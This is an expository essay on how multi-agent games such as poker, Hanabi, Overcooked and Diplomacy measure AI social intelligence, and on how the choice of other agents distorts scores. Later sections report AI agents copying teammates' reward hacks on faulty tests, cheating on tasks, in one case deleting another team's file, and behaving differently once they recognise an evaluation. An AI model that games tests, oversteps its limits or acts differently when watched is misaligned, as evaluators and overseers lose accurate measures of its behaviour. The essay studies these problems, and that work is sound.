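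Other contests had different winners. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models, and that even most of the good players had trouble with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then played one another at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. These results are compatible because each contest had a different set of players, and the last one also tested programming.

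Designers of poker contests try to reduce luck. The AI company Softmax plays each shuffled deck twice and moves the players to different seats for the second hand, so that each side gets a turn with the good cards. In six-player games, a model may also do well because another goes easy on it. Softmax checks each pair of players for signs of this and reports what it finds, but does not adjust the scores. It combines four versions of poker, from a very simple one to the full six-player game, into a single Elo ladder. This treats poker as one skill, although players can't gang up on anyone in a two-player game.

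The gaps between models can also have mundane causes, such as running out of time or repeatedly making illegal moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyses about 38,000 matches among 57 models and some human players in 30 two-player games, and separates matches that ended early for such reasons from those that reached a proper result. A model that wins because its opponents break the rules has shown that it is reliable, but not that it understands its opponents. The framework also rates each model on several skills instead of giving it one overall rating. *Poker Arena* similarly profiles seven leading models on nine abilities, such as choosing the size of a bet.

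Separate scores for reliability will matter less as models stop making elementary mistakes. Once two models both use equilibrium play in two-player poker, matches between them can no longer tell them apart, even if each hand is dealt twice. They could still differ in how much they win from weaker players, but a leaderboard that only pits the strongest models against each other would not show this.

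## Cooperative games with strong teammates

In a cooperative game, unlike in poker, players share their rewards with teammates. Everyone on a team therefore gets the same score, which can be high for a weak player with strong teammates or low for a good player with hopeless ones.

### How teammates hide a player's ability

Suppose that three predators hunt one prey, and that two capable predators catch it 98% of the time, whoever the third is. A tester wants to compare agents A, B and C, none of which is yet as good as a capable predator. If one of an agent's teammates is capable and the other never moves, the capture rate depends on the agent. If neither teammate moves, the agent rarely succeeds. All the numbers are invented:

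| The two teammates | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capable | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One capable, one motionless | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Both motionless | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Only the middle row separates the agents. Now suppose the tester draws both teammates at random from a population in which some agents are capable and the rest never move. The last column shows how many games each agent must play before the gap between A and C is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck:

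| Capable share of the population | Agent A | Agent C | Games per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 65.8% | about 50 |
| 90% | 86.6% | 93.8% | about 130 |
| 99% | 96.8% | 97.6% | about 3,400 |

As the population improves, the scores of A and C both rise, although neither agent plays differently. The gap between their scores shrinks from 20 points to less than one. If every game had one capable and one motionless teammate, ten games per agent would be enough.

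Strong teammates can hide a player's ability, but in some games they are needed to reveal it. In the 2014 predator-prey game, for example, the predator being evaluated decides the outcome only if both its teammates hunt well. A task that needs a certain number of capable players reveals the most about an agent when it has one fewer capable teammate than that number.

### Private conventions

Good players can also fail as a team. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and receive 1 point if they choose the same one. They cannot tell the levers apart, so they match one time in ten. In a second version, one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Two programs that train together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because no pair can do better. But another pair will probably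 have settled on a different lever, so if the pairs swap partners, they can expect only about 0.11 points. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. In this game, training for the highest score with a familiar partner therefore teaches programs a worse choice for playing with a stranger.

In a cooperative game, a strong player can do badly if its partner does not play as it expects. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* that each player in such a game can follow a different equilibrium without losing anything. An opponent's mistakes do no harm either. In an example from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, a program that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects a reward of 3 but gets 7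 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 but gets 1, because its plan only works if its partner plays correctly.

### Hanabi with partners and strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, with cards from 1 to 5 in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint, such as which of a teammate's cards are red. There are too few tokens to describe every card fully, so good players also consider why a teammate gave a particular hint. The maximum score is 25, and the third wrong play ends the game.

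Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test of how well a program plays with copies of itself and with unfamiliar teammates. They trained learning programs separately and then paired the ten best with one another and with a program of a different design. In two-player games, each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. With other partners the scores fell sharply, and some programs scored almost zero with every other partner. The programs had learned different codes. One used colour hints to signal that its teammate could discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

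Some of the best Hanabi scores among copies of the same program came from hand-written codes. HatBot gives each recommendation, such as "play your second card", a number, then gives a hint that stands for the total of its teammates' numbers. Each teammate can see the other hands, so it works out their numbers and subtracts them to find its own. WTFWThat, which uses a related code, averaged 24.89 in five-player games and reached the maximum score of 25 in 91.5% of them. Players need to know such a code in advance, but they don't need to work out what anyone is thinking, so a near-perfect score among copies is weak evidence of insight into other players.

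Hu and colleagues tried to prevent private codes with a training method called other-play. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so the method gives each player its own random relabelling of them in every training game. A program can then no longer learn that "blue" means "discard your fourth card", because its partner may see the same hint as "red". They added the method to an existing training program called SAD, with and without an extra task in which the program predicts whether its own cards are playable. For each version they trained twelve programs and paired them, an arrangement known as cross-play:

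| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four versions score close to a ceiling and within 0.16 points of one another when they play with their training partners, but their scores are almost 20 points apart when they play with strangers.

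Cross-play between programs from the same method is still an easier test than playing with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, each of whom played one game with an other-play program and one with an earlier self-play program. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs trained the same way from different random starts, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play program averaged 15.75 with people and did better than the self-play program in 15 of 20 comparisons using the same deck. It was fairly clearly the better partner for people, but each person played only one game with each program, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

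Other-play does not remove every arbitrary choice. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by its standard, so two programs may still choose differently. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for their formal version of the problem. However, they concluded that this formal version was the wrong one, because the goal was to coordinate without arbitrary agreements.

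In games with three or more players, a good player may fail because its teammates cannot work with each other. Bard and colleagues therefore recommend filling the other slots with copies of a single agent. They also suggest letting the evaluated agent study ten games that its teammates have played among themselves, so it has a chance to recognise their conventions.

### Overcooked and human partners

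Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Both cooks receive 20 points per soup. Some of the game's five kitchen layouts mainly require the cooks to stay out of each other's way, while others require them to divide the work.

Some programs trained with copies of themselves or a small group of similar programs, and others trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. All of them then played with a second imitation model, built from different recordings, and with 60 people. Programs that had trained without imitated human play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the second imitation model. In one kitchen layout, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. With people, the program trained on imitated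 human play did better than the alternatives in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The gap was smaller with people than with the imitation model, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people had learned to work around the programs' habits. For example, a program might keep taking one route to the serving counter even when its partner was blocking it, and people learned to move. This means an agent's inability to adapt can go unnoticed when its partner is adaptable.

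A competent partner can also prevent an agent from learning. In most layouts, programs that trained only with a competent imitation model let it earn the points alone and never became good cooks. Carroll and colleagues had to train them with copies of themselves before introducing the model. The Forced Coordination layout avoided this problem because neither cook can serve a soup alone. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the weaker cook limits the score in this layout, so a good agent looks poor when its partner is poor.

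Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, questioned whether Overcooked tests coordination at all. They trained ten programs separately and found that, in three of the five layouts, the programs performed much worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. They then repeated the training with many episodes starting from situations that had come up between mismatched partners, and changed nothing else. Each program still trained only with its own partner, so separately trained programs had no opportunity to agree on conventions.

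| Layout | Own partner | Other partners | Own partner, varied starts | Other partners, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with unfamiliar partners rose steeply. Much of the original failure had come from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on the wrong counter, which a program can learn to handle without understanding its partner. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the old game was unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Their new version hides some information from each cook, and in some layouts the partners have to establish a signal during play. The training methods they tried did badly there.

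### Language models as partners

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi, each in a team with copies of itself. The best models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged about 15 to 18 points, well below programs built for the game. But the language models seemed better than such programs at playing with unfamiliar partners. In a version where the models had to keep track of the game themselves, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and otherwise only o4-mini scored in between, whereas a mixed team of conventionally trained programs often scores far worse than either program does with its own copies. The researchers tested only one pair of models this way and call the evidence preliminary.

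Mixed teams of this kind also show how much weak teammates can hide a player's ability. When one Grok 3 Mini took a fifth of the turns, the team's score rose by about 1.7 points. Ranking players by team score would still place that Grok 3 Mini far below an identical one playing with copies of itself.

Newer models have largely closed the gap on OvercookedV2. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to cooperate with independently written partners, but could test each program only with a copy of itself. The table compares these models with earlier training methods on an OvercookedV2 layout where partners must form a convention during play, and on the nine-card version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, with perfect memory. "Others" means partners from separate runs of the same method or model.

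| Method or model | OvercookedV2, own partner | OvercookedV2, others | Yokai, own partner | Yokai, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 145 | −81 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Two programs can now play well together without having trained together, but not all models' programs do this equally well. On a wider layout of the same kind, Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 points with their own partners to 120 with others, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 231 to 218.

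Two runs of one model may agree simply because they reason alike. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by models from different families also worked well together, which reduces this concern. But all these models learned from human writing, so they may share habits that a different kind of partner would lack. They also found that more capable models write programs that coordinate better, which leaves open how far the test measures anything beyond general ability.

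Hanabi can be used to test how well players cooperate with unfamiliar partners, because people have written down conventions for it. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a beginner's set of these conventions, and the programs the models wrote played better with a bot that follows them than earlier methods did. The programs did less well than the strongest specialised players when paired with copies of themselves or with programs from other runs. A hybrid, in which a program written by a language model guided standard training, got the best results with the bot and with other bots trained on records of human games.

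*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes bots that stand in for human teammates in Hanabi. The bots first learned to imitate human players. When three purely imitative bots played together, they scored zero in 70.92% of games. Further training, designed to keep them close to human play, cut this to 0.27%. The purely imitative bots would have lowered the score of even an excellent agent. The bots with further training make the test fairer, but they make fewer of the blunders that an agent might have to handle with real beginners.

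### Agreeable partners in conversation

Some tests of social intelligence use conversations instead of games with fixed moves. In SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, two language models play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller. A judge, usually another language model, reads the conversation and rates each character on several scales, including whether it achieved its goal and how the relationship changed. The SOTOPIA paper found that GPT-4's ratings could stand in for human ratings on some of these scales, including goal achievement.

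The partner affects the score in a negotiation as much as a teammate does in a hunt. Suppose the evaluated agent is selling a bicycle and would accept £100, and the buyer would pay up to £200. If the buyer is very agreeable and accepts any price up to its limit, the best result goes to whichever seller happens to open with a high price, and a seller gains nothing by carefully finding out what the buyer needs. A capable and fair-minded buyer may propose £150 and explain why, so any seller that says yes gets the same result. A buyer that bargains hard but can be persuaded would better distinguish between sellers of different skill.

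A strong partner can make up for a weak agent even more easily when both characters want the same thing. If two flatmates have to plan a party, a capable partner can ask about the other's preferences, correct misunderstandings and suggest a plan. The evaluated agent only has to agree for both characters to achieve their goals. A less capable partner would leave more of this work to the agent. As partners improve, scores may therefore rise because the conversations go better, even if the evaluated agent has not improved.

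Agreeableness is a realistic concern because language models are known to tend to agree with their users' views. Two agreeable models can quickly reach a friendly agreement even if neither has understood what the other wanted, and a judge that rewards a pleasant tone may rate the result highly. Changing the judge can also change the scores, even with the same speakers, so comparing scores between years requires the same partner and judge.

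### Teammates that cheat

Teammates can affect an agent's behavior as well as its score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial language models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a particular test and told them to report a task they could not complete. In the team conditions, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions.

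Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Unlike Hanabi players, the agents did not share a reward, so the study is evidence about how teammates influence agents rather than about cooperative skill.

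The choice of teammates also changed how models compared. When the record contained no accepted cheats, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. With one accepted cheat in the record, the rates were 86% and 58%, a clear difference in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A test with only honest teammates would not have shown most of these differences.

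It is less clear how much the agents were responding to their teammates as teammates. One sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat without seeing anyone else's work. A teammate's cheat also gave agents a useful example of code that passed. In one experiment, showing agents such code without naming a source raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the code to a teammate made no further difference.

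Other results suggest that approval matters. Agents copied the same cheat in 68% of cases instead of 96% when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after a warning from one honest teammate, and 2 after two warnings. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

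The influence of earlier teammates can carry over into the next task. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A tester who runs several games in one conversation may therefore be measuring the effect of teammates from earlier games.

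## Winning without social skill

A game can also stop measuring social intelligence when the agent being tested wins in a way the tester didn't intend. Stronger opponents don't cause this problem, and testing the agent against them may not fix it.

The 2014 paper gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. A match against an even better player would have shown more about its search, but nothing about how it would fare in a negotiation. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo advise testers to use such a wide range of games and players that no pre-programmed strategy is best for all of them. They see similar specialisation in animals such as lions, which are good at predicting how zebras will move but may be worse at predicting other prey.

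### Poker without reading the opponent

A poker player can bluff well without knowing anything about the opponent, even though hidden cards and bluffing make poker look like a better test of social skill than chess. A very small version of the game shows this. The bettor holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, the caller holds a king, and the pot contains one chip. The bettor may bet another chip, and the caller must then match it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

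The bettor should always bet with the ace. In equilibrium play, it also bluffs with the queen half the time, and the caller matches half of all bets. The table shows the bettor's average gain in chips, including the pot:

| What the bettor does with the queen | Caller always folds | Caller always matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

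A bettor that bluffs half the time earns 0.75 chips whatever the caller does. Opponent modelling could raise this to 1 chip, but a wrong guess would lower it to 0.5.

In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play can also win against weak players. Suppose the players swap roles and the new bettor holds the ace but forgets to bet. It wins 1 chip, but betting would have won 1.5 on average against a caller that matches half the time. The caller profits from the mistake without needing to notice it. Full-sized poker gives even experts many more chances to make such mistakes.

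Poker programs usually find their strategies through self-play, with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the program starts with all three moves equally likely, and its copy plays paper. Scissors would have scored 1 point more than the program's average, rock 1 point less, and paper the same. The program adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each move. In the next round it chooses only among moves with a positive total, in proportion to the totals, so it plays scissors. If the copy now plays rock, the totals become 2 for paper, 1 for scissors and 0 for rock, so the program next plays paper two times in three and scissors one time in three. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these mixtures approaches an equilibrium. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the poker version keeps separate totals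 for every situation that a player can tell apart.

*SpinGPT* (2025) reports that a program called Cepheus came close to perfect play in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2015, and that DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals two years later at the much larger game without fixed bet sizes. DeepStack keeps track of which hands it could be holding, given its bets so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, it can update both without knowing which hands the opponent is likely to hold.

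Libratus used its opponents' moves mainly to repair weak spots in its own strategy rather than to look for weaknesses in theirs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the program used these moves to identify which parts of the game to work out in more detail. In 2019, Pluribus, which combined self-play with search, beat professionals at six-player poker.

These programs reason about others in the sense that an equilibrium strategy has to allow for what opponents could infer from each bet. A player that bet only with good cards, for example, would be easy to read. But the calculation is the same for every opponent, so a victory over experts doesn't show that a program can learn a particular opponent's habits. The language models in recent poker contests are still far from equilibrium play, but a model that can write and run code could build a program of this kind instead of studying its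 opponents.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. All players move at the same time. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a province, and players may support each other's units. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

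Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this game using only self-play. They also trained one for France against Austria, a popular two-player version with the same map and nearly the same rules. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves per turn, so even the two-player version is very difficult. Top players of that version could practise against DORA as often as they liked before their official games, but DORA still averaged 78% of the points over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

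The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another in the seven-player game. If the programs were equally good, each player would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on records of human games. The "human-start program" learned from human games before improving through self-play.

| Evaluated agent | The six other players | Evaluated agent's score |
|---|---|---|
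| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, although a single SearchBot among DORAs was almost helpless. DORA also did badly among programs trained the same way from a different random start. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that two players can gain by attacking a third together, but only if they agree on who attacks and who supports. A support order has no effect unless it matches the other player's move exactly. Each group of programs had probably settled on its own habits, as the Hanabi programs did with their hints.

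The two versions suggest that whether a game requires understanding others depends on its structure as well as its difficulty. In the two-player version, DORA handled an enormous number of possible moves and beat experts without training on human games. In the seven-player version, it needed allies, and self-play had trained it for allies that played as it did. Pluribus succeeded at six-player poker, so the number of players is not decisive on its own. Poker players gain little by helping one another, and the rules forbid collusion.

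Equilibrium play is safe against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) stresses that no amount of computation can guarantee this in games with cooperation. For example, a language that programs invented through self-play would almost certainly not be English.

The researchers behind that paper kept their program, Diplodocus, close to human play. The basic rule gives each action a probability in proportion to

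τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is the program's estimate of how good the action is, and λ determines how much human habits count. Suppose that people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, and the program values B more highly by 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the program chooses B 23% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B almost always, and an ally who expects A is left without support. In a tournament of 200 games, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

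Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used a similar method in the full game, where players negotiate in private messages. It used a model trained on human games to predict the other players' moves from the board and their messages. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in the seven-player game only against other programs. Success in this game doesn't necessarily show insight into individuals. The human-start program did very well among SearchBots because it had learned how people usually play, and it could have used that knowledge against any of them. Diplomacy tests whether a player fits in with a population, which is more than two-player poker requires. A test of whether an agent can adapt to one unusual ally would have to include such an ally.

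### Faults in the game

An agent can also win by exploiting a mistake in the game. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. Up to this point, each side was responding to what the other might do. Then the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground. In other runs, hiders forced the ramps out through the walls of the arena.

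Strong opponents can sometimes close a loophole in the simulation. The hiders eventually locked all the boxes in place before the seekers could ride them. But the seekers could not retrieve a ramp that had left the arena. A score that depends on a fault like this would drop as soon as the designers fixed the simulation, even if the agent predicted others just as well as before.

Even occasional exploitation can change a ranking. Suppose one agent never exploits faults and wins 50% of its games. Another agent wins 20% of its games by exploiting a fault, but wins only 40% of the rest. Its total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, so it ranks above the better player.

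Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

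These rates suggest that testers cannot assume honest play, although they were not measured in games with other players. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats this as a threat to validity, because a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw. The US standards agency NIST expects the threat to grow if more capable models also become better at finding new ways to cheat. Gray Swan's results show that a model can be highly capable and still cheat very rarely, at least in a test.

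### Recognising the test

A model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Models often remark that they seem to be in an evaluation and guess at its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Most social benchmarks are even easier to recognize, since a model playing Werewolf can easily tell that it is in a game. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments in which people act differently because they know they are being studied. Testers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

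A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantial choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

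Some experiments directly change whether a model believes it is being tested. In one described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning into transcripts that had none. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, but it shows how a low cheating rate could depend on what the model believes about the test.

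The effect can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This may also explain why the added line affected Fable 5.2, since the line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

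In a social game, a model's guess about the purpose of the test could affect its result as much as its skill does. A model may offer an even split if it thinks a bargaining game tests fairness, but bargain much harder if it thinks the game measures profit. Neither result shows how it would bargain for a real customer. A model could also act generously towards the other players only while it expects an evaluator to approve, in which case the tester has measured how the model responds to an evaluator.

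### Should any route to a good result count?

If social intelligence means performance among others, how an agent wins may seem irrelevant. A program that beats professionals at poker by playing an equilibrium strategy has done well among others, and the definition doesn't exclude its method. I think this argument has some force. People still consider a professional good at poker if she has memorised how often to bluff. A definition based on results also lets testers compare people, animals and machines without first agreeing on what goes on inside them.

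When an agent can win without social skill, its score no longer predicts how it will behave in other social settings. Most people who read a benchmark want to know things like whether the system can work with a new colleague or notice that a customer has misunderstood an offer, and bluffing at the right frequency helps with neither. Performance can change sharply even between two versions of Diplomacy, where the same training method beat experts in one and scored below average in the other.

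Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo can answer part of this, because their definition sums results over many environments and many other agents. A poker specialist would do badly in most of those environments, so its total would be low. This defends the definition, but not a benchmark that uses one game and reports the result as social intelligence. They also want tests to require the evaluated agent to understand or influence the other agents, and to exclude problems that general intelligence can solve without social intelligence.

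Requiring a highly capable agent to win through social skill, and not general reasoning alone, may be too strict. If a model did well in a hundred very different social games by general reasoning alone, we would have good reason to expect it to do well in the next one, whatever we called the ability. How a model wins matters most when the range of games is narrow, because the tester then has little other evidence of how it would do in new ones.

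A wider range of games does not help if the agent recognises all of them as tests and behaves differently elsewhere. In the 2014 paper's terms, the score is then biased because the tester samples only situations where the agent believes it is being tested. Playing more of these games will not bring the score closer to the agent's performance in other situations.

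## Choosing the other agents so that the test keeps measuring

A wider range of games helps only if the other agents are suitable. Scores stop separating good players when the other agents are too weak, too strong or too familiar, and agents that work for testing one generation of systems may not work for the next. Proposals for choosing these agents go back to 2011, and some researchers have since built tests that partly implement them.

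### The circular problem

A tester can judge the difficulty of a maze by counting its dead ends, but the difficulty of a game with other players also depends on how capable those players are. Measuring their capability takes another social test, and the players in that test need testing too. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call this a circular problem.

Their 2012 experiments, with up to six agents in nine cells, suggest that the two kinds of difficulty add up. They estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of its map and of the paths that Good and Evil followed. Three learning programs sharing an environment tended to score higher in simpler environments, but their scores also depended heavily on which other agents were present. Compression gives a rough measure of a map's complexity, but no comparable measure exists for the other agents' ability.

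The random agent's score, which marks the zero point of the scale, also shifted. It averages 0 on its own but averaged slightly less when all six agents competed, because the others took most of the positive rewards and left it the negative ones.

A tester could avoid this circularity by picking the other agents at random. According to Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, this leads to a "relativist view of intelligence", in which a tester can compare two agents but cannot place them on a universal scale. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already complained that the results of two consecutive AI contests are not comparable.

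### Random environments contain hardly any other agents

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could score any system, natural or artificial, at any level of ability. They built on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

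This weighting nearly eliminates social situations, because a program that produces a world with other capable agents in it has to be long, so that world gets a tiny weight. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) puts the probability of meeting other agents at almost zero for most ways of writing the programs. An agent could therefore get an excellent score without ever dealing with another agent, and the paper compares using such a measure to evaluating intelligent agents for Mars.

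### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Their alternative puts other agents into the environments deliberately and lets selection make those agents more capable. They named it the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two naturalists who proposed evolution by natural selection. In the version that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Draw an environment at random, without any players, giving simpler environments a higher probability.
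2. Draw several agents in the same way. Most of them will be very simple programs.
3. Let the agents act for a number of steps, and record each agent's average reward.
4. Remove some agents at random, with a higher probability for those that have done badly. Replace them with agents drawn from the previous generation's distribution.
5. Now and then, replace the environment with a new random one but keep the agents.
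6. Use the resulting mix of agents as the starting point for the next generation, and repeat.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest one possible formula for the probability of removing an agent at each step:

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

R is the agent's average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small constants. Suppose that δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001. A skilled agent with an average reward of 0.8 then has a 1.1% chance of removal at each step and lasts about 91 steps. An unskilled agent with an average reward of 0 has a 5.1% chance and lasts about 20 steps. If 10% of the agents in the initial draw are skilled and each generation runs until the mix settles, the population changes like this:

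| Generation | Skilled agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 92% |

The ratio of skilled to unskilled agents grows by a factor of 4.6 each generation, because skilled agents last 4.6 times as long. The example assumes that rewards stay the same as the population improves. In a competitive game they would fall, and an agent that did well in generation 1 might do badly in generation 3. The purpose of the method is to make each generation a more demanding society than the one before.

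The process is much simpler than biological evolution because agents don't reproduce, mutate or inherit anything. The environment changes occasionally, which favours agents that can deal with one another over agents that have adapted to one particular world.

Nobody could carry out the process as defined. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the computable substitutes would take far too long. Without mutation, selection can only keep agents that the random draw produces. An agent whose shortest program is 100 bits long would come up about once in 10³⁰ draws, and a capable agent would need a much longer program.

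The definition also leaves many choices open, including the removal formula, the number of agents and the number of generations. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that these choices give infinitely many definitions of intelligence.

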